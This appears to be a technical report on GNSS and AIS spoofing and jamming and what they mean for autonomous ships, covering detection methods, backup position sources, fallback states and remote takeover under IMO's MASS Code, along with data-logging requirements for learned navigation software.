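A false AIS report can match a genuine radar echo, so an attacker may not need to fake the radar contact. Walter and colleagues found that a basic fusion system accepted a false report placed at a small real object, such as a buoy. They added the size check for that reason, since a buoy does not look like a tanker on radar. The check does not help when the false report concerns a real ship of about the right size.

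The other assumption is that real objects show up on several sensors. A wooden boat without AIS may appear only in the camera picture, and the rule that rejects a misleading patch would count against the boat too. The test without an attack hints at this problem. All its contacts were real, and the average error fell from 0.38 to 0.25, but the spread of the errors grew from 0.17 to 0.24. Confidence may therefore have fallen for some real contacts while it rose for most. Those few matter more for collision avoidance than the average does, and the paper does not list them.

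### Tests inside the GNSS receiver

A receiver can check for signs of counterfeit signals before it calculates a position. These include a sudden change in signal strength and a jump in the receiver's clock error, which normally changes smoothly. The survey *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026) cites work on monitoring clock drift, on comparison with inertial sensors and on pooling measurements from many phones. Ships could pool their measurements in a similar way, as the crews off Long Beach did by radio.

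The direction a signal comes from is a stronger clue. Real satellite signals arrive from all over the sky, while those from a single counterfeit transmitter all come from the same direction. Two antennas a short distance apart can detect the difference, because the delay between a signal reaching one and reaching the other depends on its direction. Bhatti and Humphreys considered this the most promising method for ships, which have more room and a larger budget for a second antenna than a phone or a small drone. Researchers from Cornell University took such a detector to sea on the *White Rose of Drachs* in 2014.

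Directional antennas suppress signals that arrive from the direction of the interference. They help against both jamming and spoofing, but they also weaken the signal from any satellite in the same part of the sky.

Signal authentication lets a receiver check cryptographically that its navigation data came from the satellite. In 2017 Bhatti and Humphreys described all civil GNSS signals as unauthenticated, but Galileo has offered free authentication since July 2025. It uses TESLA, the delayed-key method that researchers have proposed for AIS shore stations. The receiver must support the service and needs a roughly correct clock from another source. Authentication covers the content of the message but not its time of arrival, so genuine signals that have been rebroadcast can pass the check and still produce a false position. Jamming still makes the receiver lose its position fix.

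### Positions from other sources

A ship that has detected a false GNSS position still needs a true one, and dead reckoning is accurate enough only for a while. The table compares the alternatives. The radar figures come from Dagdilelis and colleagues, and the eLoran figure comes from the *Pole Star* trial. Entries without a named source are based on general engineering knowledge.

| Source | Accuracy | Availability in 2026 | What it still shares with GNSS |
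|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated GNSS | As for GNSS | Galileo, with a suitable receiver | Satellites, frequencies and exposure to jamming |
| Directional antennas | As for GNSS | On sale, but uncommon on merchant ships | Satellites and frequencies |
| eLoran | 8.1 m, 95 percent of the time, in the 2008 trial | Regional, including South Korea | Time, if the stations set their clocks by GNSS |
| Low-orbit satellites | Often tens of metres or worse | Commercial service from Iridium | A clear view of the sky; in some systems, orbits and time from GNSS |
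| Radar and chart | 61 m from the shoreline, 21 m with buoys | Radar on most large ships; automatic matching in research | A rough starting position, if it comes from GNSS |
| Cameras | Depends on distance and landmarks | Mostly research | Time stamps, if the clock runs on GNSS |

eLoran is the most independent of the radio systems. Its long waves are far from the GNSS frequencies and much stronger on arrival, so a jammer built for GNSS does not affect it. But coverage ends some distance from the stations, and somebody has to pay for them. The United States switched off the older Loran-C in 2010. South Korea is expanding its eLoran system by three stations because of interference from North Korea, according to RNTF's *GPS Backup* (2026). RNTF's *eLoran proposal in Canada, research in Europe* (2026) reports a proposal for a Canadian system and three projects of the European Space Agency. The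 title of Inside GNSS's *eLoran Surging as Protection for GNSS and Users* (2026) is more optimistic than a proposal and three research projects would justify, and a ship on a Pacific crossing can't plan on a signal.

Satellites in low orbits are much nearer than GNSS satellites, so their signals can arrive far stronger and are harder to jam. In The Maritime Executive's *From Signal Warfare to Safe Passage*, the satellite operator Iridium says that a trusted source of position and time is already available to shipping companies. Iridium sells such a service, so its statement is evidence that the service is available, but not that it works well. Its frequencies are close to those of GPS, so a wideband jammer could affect both.

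Other proposals use signals not designed for navigation. The Maritime Executive's *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals* proposes using existing communications satellites and mobile phone masts, though masts are useful only near the coast. *GNSS Spoofing Detection via Opportunistic IRIDIUM Signals* (2020) aims only to check a GNSS fix, which requires less accuracy than replacing it. A source accurate to 200 metres can reveal a 5-kilometre error in position, even though it is too imprecise for berthing.

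Radar and cameras need no outside transmitter. Researchers are still studying how to locate an autonomous vessel by the coastline, for instance in *The Coastline as a Structural Constraint* (2026). *Drone Carrier* (2025) describes a field test off Abu Dhabi in which the researchers removed every GPS antenna from an uncrewed vessel and its drone. The vessel got its heading first from a camera on shore, then from its own camera and finally from its radar. The vessel found the target ship among seven others in an area of 3 square kilometres and attached itself to it.

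That is a demanding manoeuvre, but the vessel only had to reach an object it could see. It did not have to fix its position on a chart, as a ship must to avoid a shoal. Removing the antennas also simulates a loss of signal that the software can readily detect. If a false position had still been coming in, the software would first have had to identify it as false and reject it.

Even celestial navigation depends on a clock, because a navigator or an automatic star tracker needs the time to turn the height of a star into a longitude. Bhatti and Humphreys calculate that a clock error of 5 seconds shifts the longitude by 0.02 degrees, or about 1.2 nautical miles at the equator. They consider clock errors below ten seconds comparable to the method's other errors. A false GNSS time that is wrong by minutes would cause a much larger error, so the ship needs a clock that can run without GNSS.

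### IMO's guidelines on position data

IMO first set a performance standard for receivers that combine signals from several satellite systems and, optionally, from land-based systems such as eLoran. It then issued guidelines for the onboard software that processes position, navigation and timing data. This software checks data from the GNSS receivers and equipment such as radar, gyrocompass and echo sounder for consistency, then outputs the position with an indication of how reliable it is.

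Such an indication helps only if the equipment that uses the position also reads the indication. The *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot did not read it. A learned policy would need the indication as one of its inputs.

The value of the indication also depends on the checks used to produce it. Two GNSS receivers can give the same false position, and a comparison with log and compass may not reveal a slow drift. Near land, radar can give the software a better check, if the installer has connected it.

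The guidelines date from 16 June 2017, the same month that navigation systems wrongly placed ships off Novorossiysk at an airport. They are recommendations, so shipowners do not have to install such software. The list of navigation documents that IMO published in 2025 shows no revision of the 2017 text. The same list includes the fifth revision of guidance on radio equipment.

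## What a ship must do and record when an input fails

A ship that detects a bad input still needs a safe way to continue or stop, and investigators may later need a record of what it did. The MASS Code covers both, but it is voluntary. IMO therefore wrote it with "should" throughout, and it binds a ship only if the flag state, the country that registers the ship, makes compliance a condition of approval.

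The Code covers cargo ships under chapter I of SOLAS, which generally applies only to international voyages. IMO excludes high-speed cargo craft and warships, and invites governments to apply the Code as far as practicable to autonomous ships under 500 gross tonnage. Taken literally, the Code's scope leaves out all four Japanese ships in commercial service, since one is a passenger ferry and the others sail domestic routes, but Japan can still apply the Code to them.

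### The duties that concern faulty inputs

The table applies the most relevant paragraphs to a ship's own position.

| Paragraph | What IMO expects | Example for the ship's position |
|---|---|---|
| 7.8 | A risk assessment that covers random, systematic and systemic hazards | A broken cable; a wrong setting; healthy parts that together act on a false fix |
| 7.9 | Protection against single failures and against foreseeable events that affect several systems at once | A jammer that silences both GNSS receivers |
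| 8.3.2.2 | Systems that can detect whether they are within their ODD | A track controller that stops when it has no trustworthy position |
| 8.4 | Fallback states that designers define in advance and can test | A way to wait safely without GNSS |
| 9.6 and 9.9 | Redundancy, fault tolerance and accurate data | A second source of position that does not depend on satellites |
| 10.6 and 10.7 | Software that behaves consistently in varied circumstances and lets people check it and take over | A warning when the sources of position disagree |
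| 16.3.2 | Safe operation by other means if the autonomous navigation system fails | Steering by remote control |
| 16.4.2 | Continuous monitoring of all information needed for safe navigation | Radar, depth and log compared with the fix |

The Code is meant to be technology-neutral and never mentions satellite navigation, jamming or spoofing, so the risk assessment has to cover them. Paragraph 7.9 gives an approving authority the best grounds to require this, but it covers only foreseeable events within the ship's operational envelope. A designer could therefore exclude jamming from the envelope, but would gain little, because a ship that encountered jamming would then be outside its envelope and would have to enter a fallback state that works without GNSS.

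The standard for the data link to shore is lower. The link should keep its full capacity after a single failure, and any further redundancy depends on the risk assessment.

Paragraph 8.3.2.2 sets no maximum acceptable error and no time limit for detecting errors. An authority might accept an undetected error of 116 metres, as in the Danish radar test, on an open coast but reject it in a harbour entrance.

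Chapter 10 is hard to apply to learned components. IMO expects software to be transparent and explainable "for all decision-making processes", but doesn't mention machine learning. Nobody can yet tell from a large neural network's weights why a ship made a particular turn. A flag state will have to decide whether test results and a record of inputs and outputs are enough.

Designers must submit a test plan that considers "incorrect and unexpected inputs and input sequences and timing", as well as faults and fallback states. For GNSS, a sensible minimum would be to test the software with lost, frozen, offset and slowly drifting positions and record what the ship does. IMO recommends model tests or simulations first but does not accept simulation as a replacement for full-scale tests. A ship may start operating during the trials under a provisional certificate that limits it to a set period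 and area.

### Losing GNSS in a busy strait

Suppose an uncrewed 150-metre container ship is sailing through a strait at 14 knots, in the middle of a traffic lane 2 nautical miles wide. Its operating envelope allows it to continue without GNSS in good visibility at up to 7 knots, if it can fix its position by radar and a remote operator takes control within ten minutes. A jammer then blocks the signal to both GNSS receivers.

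| Minute | What happens | State of the ship |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both fixes disappear, track control stops, and the autopilot holds the heading by gyrocompass | Degraded: track control is outside its ODD, but the ship is within its envelope |
| 1 | Software takes positions from radar and chart, starts to slow the ship and alerts the operator | Degraded |
| 7 | The operator understands the situation and takes control | Degraded |
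| 20 | The data link fails, so no operator is in control | Fallback: the ship leaves the lane and anchors |
| 60 | GNSS and the data link return | Fallback, until the ship meets the conditions for recovery |

IMO expects each situation to raise no more than one alert, if practicable, with enough information for the operator to understand the consequences. Here, a good alert would show the loss of both receivers, the accuracy of the radar position and the distance to the nearest shoal.

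Slowing down gives the ship more time before it reaches anything ahead, but it does not slow its sideways drift. An unmeasured cross-current of 1 knot would carry the ship from the middle of the lane to its edge in an hour at either speed. At 7 knots, the ship drifts twice as far for every mile along the lane as it does at 14 knots. Slowing down also makes the ship an obstacle, since a ship 1.5 miles behind that keeps to 14 knots would catch up in 13 minutes.

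Designers must define the conditions for leaving a fallback state as well as for entering it. The first fixes after jamming may be false, as they were on the *Pole Star*, so the software might wait until GNSS has agreed with radar for ten minutes. Without such a delay, a ship at the edge of the jammed area could switch repeatedly between normal operation and fallback.

### Fallbacks that still need a position

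Several obvious fallbacks use the input that has just failed.

| Fallback | Hidden use of GNSS | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position with propellers and thrusters | The position to hold | Radar or laser distances to fixed objects |
| Anchor | Choice of a spot clear of cables and traffic; the alarm for a dragging anchor | Radar distances to landmarks; depth soundings |
| Stop and drift | None for stopping; the forecast of where the ship will drift | Radar distances; depth soundings |
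| Slow down and hold heading | Heading, if the ship has only a satellite compass | Gyrocompass |
| Sail to a waiting area | The whole route | Positions from radar and chart |
| Hand over to a remote operator | The aim of some satellite antennas; the operator's chart | A coastal radio or mobile link; the radar picture |

A ship trying to hold position without a position fix cannot tell that it has moved unless it measures its distance from something fixed or its speed over the seabed. Anchoring can also depend on satellite navigation, because a common way to detect a dragging anchor is to watch the GNSS position for movement. IMO expects crewless ships to be able to anchor automatically or by remote control during a fallback.

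Depending on the risk assessment, IMO expects more than one independent fallback state to be available at any time. Holding position and sailing to a waiting area are not independent if both rely on GNSS, because jamming would rule out both. In the example, the ship lost its link and had to anchor, so its safety depended on radar positions good enough to find a suitable spot.

Disconnecting the GNSS receiver during a trial would expose most of these dependencies, but it would not show how the ship responds to a false position. If the reported position drifts east at half a metre a second, a ship trying to stay in place will move west at the same speed, or 300 metres in ten minutes. Software that enters a fallback state because an input is suspect therefore has to stop using that input, including any copies that reach it through other equipment.

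A false position can also affect the decision to enter a fallback state. The operational envelope includes the area where the ship may operate. If GNSS spoofing places the ship at an inland airport, the software may treat the ship as outside this area and stop it in the middle of a traffic lane. A smaller error could prevent the software from detecting that the ship has left the area.

### When every ship falls back at once

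One ship anchoring beside a traffic lane is a nuisance, but a jammer affects every ship in range. Suppose all the ships in the lane are autonomous, sail 1.5 miles apart at 14 knots, and slow to 7 knots when they enter the jammed area. About nine ships an hour keep arriving, so the gaps shrink to 0.75 miles. Once the slower traffic has filled the area, a 12-mile stretch of the lane inside it holds 16 ships instead of 8.

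IMO's model for describing an operational envelope suggests a limit on the number of ships within six miles. If that limit were 12, the slowdown would put the ships outside their envelopes, and each would have to enter a fallback state because the others had also slowed down.

The ships might then all choose the same anchorage. A 150-metre ship with 200 metres of chain out can swing through a circle about 700 metres across. A waiting area one mile square has room for about five such circles, so at nine arrivals an hour it would fill in about half an hour.

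Few autonomous ships are in service, so the risk that many will choose the same fallback at once is still hypothetical. However, the Code does little to prevent it. A fallback must not harm other ships, but the risk assessment covers one ship and its functions, and the Code does not require anyone to simulate twenty ships making the same choice. Under the closest provision, the control centre ashore should treat an abnormal situation affecting more than one autonomous ship as an alarm. A vessel traffic service with its own radar could assign speeds and anchorages, if the ships could still receive its instructions and their software could act on them.

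### What a remote operator can take over

Under the Code, remote operators should always be "able and prepared to take over" from the software. They should have "ample time" to understand the situation, and the override should work immediately. IMO does not define either requirement in seconds or minutes. Transferring control may take a second, but the operator needs much longer to work out where the ship is and what nearby traffic is doing.

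The time available depends on the traffic. Suppose a ferry is crossing the strait at 20 knots, at right angles to the container ship and on a collision course with it. The container ship is still doing 14 knots, so the two approach each other at about 24 knots. From 4 miles apart, they would collide in just under ten minutes. If the container ship has to start its turn when they are 1.5 miles apart, the operator has about six minutes. The operator in the example took control seven minutes after the jamming began.

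The software should therefore keep avoiding collisions during the handover, which it can do without GNSS as long as its radar works. If it switched off as soon as it lost its fix, nothing would keep the ship clear of the ferry for several minutes. IMO expects no loss of control during a transfer, and only one place may have control at a time.

An operator ashore cannot see out of the ship or feel it move, and relies on data sent over a link with limited capacity. Designers therefore have to decide in advance which data take priority when the link slows down. For a position fault, the radar picture should probably come before the ship's chart, which may show the same false position.

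Experiments with automated cars usually measure takeover time as the number of seconds before the driver steers or brakes. The results are a poor guide to ships, because a driver can see the road ahead, while a remote operator may have to work out which of several displays is wrong.

Accidents on conventional ships are less encouraging. The *Marco Polo*'s officers trusted a wrong chart for three hours, while an operator ashore saw the ship's true position on AIS. This supports giving remote operators their own sources of information, such as shore radar. But the traffic operator who dismissed the *Rosco Poplar*'s grounding alert also had such information, so it does not guarantee the right response.

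Jamming may also require one operator to take over several ships at once. If the operator needs three minutes to understand each ship's situation, the third ship waits six minutes for attention, which is all the time available in the ferry example. IMO lets one centre control several ships, and the Code sets no maximum number per operator. Each ship needs its own manning document, the centre needs a common watchkeeping plan, and operators must be able to pass alerts for selected ships to another workstation. Adding a second ship may require a new review of the approval.

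The Korean ore carrier project avoids much of this problem. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) describes a ship whose bridge is unmanned only in low-risk conditions, such as an open-ocean passage. Officers would return to the bridge before the ship reached a strait. They would still need time to respond to a fault at sea, and full night vision takes 20 minutes or more to develop after someone leaves a lit cabin.

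### What recorders keep

SOLAS requires many larger ships to carry a voyage data recorder (VDR), the marine equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. The IMO's MASS Code extends this requirement to every ship it covers. The 2012 VDR standard requires the recorder to keep at least the last 48 hours of data in protected capsules and at least 30 days in a separate memory. It records position, speed, heading, depth, AIS, the main alarms, rudder and engine orders, the radar and chart displays, and bridge and radio audio.

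These data suit a ship on which people make the decisions, because investigators can see what was on the displays and hear what the officers said about it. On an empty bridge the microphones record no discussion, so a log of the software's decisions has to take its place.

The Code calls for such a log, with enough detail to reconstruct the ship's operations, "including, where applicable, remote operations and automated decision-making processes". Owners should keep the data for at least 30 days, protect data stored on board during an incident, and give them to the flag state and accident investigators on request. The remote operations centre also needs tamper-proof storage for the information it sends and receives. Surveyors should inspect operational records during the ship's annual and intermediate surveys.

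Keeping data for thirty days is long enough after a collision, when everyone knows that the data matter, but it may not be long enough for interference that nobody noticed at the time. The Georgia Tech study, for example, appeared more than a year and a half after the interference it mapped. An owner who found their ship on one of its maps could not have checked the ship's log if the data had been overwritten after a month.

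### What a record of learned software needs

IMO doesn't list the fields a decision log should contain. The next table lists a proposed minimum for a learned component and compares it with what an ordinary VDR records.

| Field | What it helps investigators find out | In an ordinary VDR |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs, with the times of measurement and arrival | Whether a sensor was wrong or late | Partly: main navigation data and pictures of the displays, but not the full camera and lidar data |
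| Status of each input | Whether the software knew that a value was old, estimated or invalid | Partly: mainly for the ship's position |
| Fused tracks and the exact numbers given to the policy | Whether the error arose before the policy or inside it | No |
| Confidence in the position and in each track | Whether the software had any sign of trouble | No |
| Software version, network weights and settings | Which program made the decision | At most a general description of the installation |
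| Chosen action, rejected alternatives and any change by a safety filter | What the software tried to do | Only the resulting rudder and engine orders |
| Normal, degraded or fallback state, and who had control | When responsibility passed to somebody else | Alarms, but no standard field for these states |

With the software's inputs, version and memory contents, investigators can rerun the same decision. They can then replace the false position with the true one and see whether the action changes. If the ship would have turned away in time, they have good evidence that the false position caused the accident. Such evidence is missing for the *MSC Antonia* and the *Front Eagle*.

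The policy's own inputs need little storage. The tanker agent that Waltz and Okhrin trained receives about 25 numbers on its own ship and three others every 3 seconds. At 4 bytes per number, 30 days of these inputs take up less than 100 megabytes.

Camera data need the most storage. Eight high-definition cameras at 30 pictures a second produce about 1.5 gigabytes a second uncompressed, or nearly 4 million gigabytes in 30 days. Compressing each camera's video to 5 megabits a second reduces the 30-day total to about 13,000 gigabytes, which fits on a few hard disks. But compression changes the pictures slightly, and a neural network may respond differently to them than to the originals.

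One compromise is to keep compressed video throughout and save the original pictures for two minutes around each alarm, which takes about 180 gigabytes. This works for failures that raise an alarm right away, but a slow drift in position raises no alarm at the start, so the most useful original pictures may not be saved. Saving one original picture every few seconds, regardless of alarms, would reduce this gap.

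A network can assign 95 percent confidence to a ship that does not exist, so investigators cannot tell from the logged confidence value alone how reliable a detection was. They also need the developer's measurements of how often the network is right when it assigns that value.

### Interference reports and accident investigations

A ship that only logs interference does not warn other ships. Several organisations collect reports of interference, including the US Coast Guard's Navigation Center and, for the waters around the Middle East, UKMTO and the Joint Maritime Information Center. SOLAS requires masters to warn other ships of direct dangers to navigation, but it does not name GNSS interference among them. The MASS Code requires alerts to the ship's own crew, operators and master, but does not separately require ships to report interference to other ships or coastal states.

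An autonomous ship could send such a report automatically. The report would need to include the start and end times, the receivers affected, the signal strength, and whether the position disappeared or became false. It must also include the ship's position from radar or dead reckoning, because a false GNSS position would place the interference in the wrong location.

Automatic reports would provide more evidence like the seven calls off Long Beach, but they would still omit ships whose software had not detected the fault. A lack of reports from an area therefore doesn't prove that its signals are reliable.

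Flag states have to investigate very serious accidents, which include the loss of a ship, a death or severe pollution. If an autonomous ship lost GNSS, anchored and continued an hour later, this rule would not require an investigation. Yet the ship's log would show how long it took to detect the loss, whether the operator understood the alert and whether the fallback worked. Unless someone collects such logs, the owner and the software developer may be the only ones who learn from them.

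### The experience-building phase

IMO plans to collect operating experience before it makes the Code mandatory. Its Maritime Safety Committee agreed to an experience-building phase in May 2026, but the working group ran out of time to discuss how the phase should work, according to IMO's report of the session. At its next session, the committee is due to consider the framework, specifications for a shared data repository, and a reporting template that sets the data fields and formats.

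That session has not yet taken place; IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) lists it for 14 to 18 December 2026. In early December, the voluntary Code was therefore in effect without an agreed way to report how well it was working.

Governments and industry had already submitted proposals. Japan suggested three categories of feedback and a standard form. South Korea proposed three stages, modelled on the experience-building phase for IMO's ballast water rules. One Sea, an industry association, asked for standard data collection and strict deadlines. Other delegations wanted the reporting to be practical for countries with few specialists and not too burdensome. Shipping Australia argues that the phase should stress-test the Code in real operation rather than be a passive reporting exercise.

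If the template covers only accidents, the first years will probably produce almost no data on faulty inputs. Even if 20 autonomous ships sailed for a year without a grounding, the true rate could still be 0.15 groundings per ship a year, or one per ship about every seven years, which no owner would accept.

Degraded states and fallbacks should be much more frequent, so they can show weaknesses sooner. A useful template would record the following for each event:

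- the failed input, the type of failure and the way the ship detected it
- the time from the start of the fault to its detection, and from the alert to the operator's first command
- the fallback state, if the ship entered one, and whether it worked
- the software version and the place where the full log is stored

It would also need the total hours each ship operated under software control, with and without interference, because ten fallbacks in 100 hours call for a different response than ten in 10,000. The takeover times would help to define "ample time", which the Code leaves open. Owners may hesitate to share such details with competitors and insurers, so the rules on access to the repository could affect data quality as much as the form does.

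### A binding code in 2032 or 2036

According to IMO (2026), work on the mandatory code is to begin in 2028, based on the voluntary text and experience with it. IMO expects to adopt the mandatory code by 1 July 2030, for entry into force on 1 January 2032. gCaptain calls this timetable compressed for an industry where regulatory change usually takes decades.

Several delegations told the committee in May that the dates were unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group acknowledged that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as its target for adoption, which it may revisit. The delegations probably chose 2036 because IMO normally brings amendments to SOLAS into force every four years, and the next date after 2032 is 2036. Missing the July 2030 deadline by a few months could therefore delay the code by four years.

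Waiting would leave flag states approving ships under a voluntary text that each may apply differently. But the objectors have the stronger case if the binding code is to rest on operating evidence. Even if the committee agrees on a template in December 2026, a small number of ships will have produced little more than a year of standard reports before drafting begins. Six of IMO's sub-committees also have to review the text, and binding training standards for remote operators are still to come.

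IMO could keep the 2030 date for the mandatory code by adopting general duties first and adding numerical limits later, such as those for detection and takeover times. Until then, approving authorities would still have to set those limits themselves.
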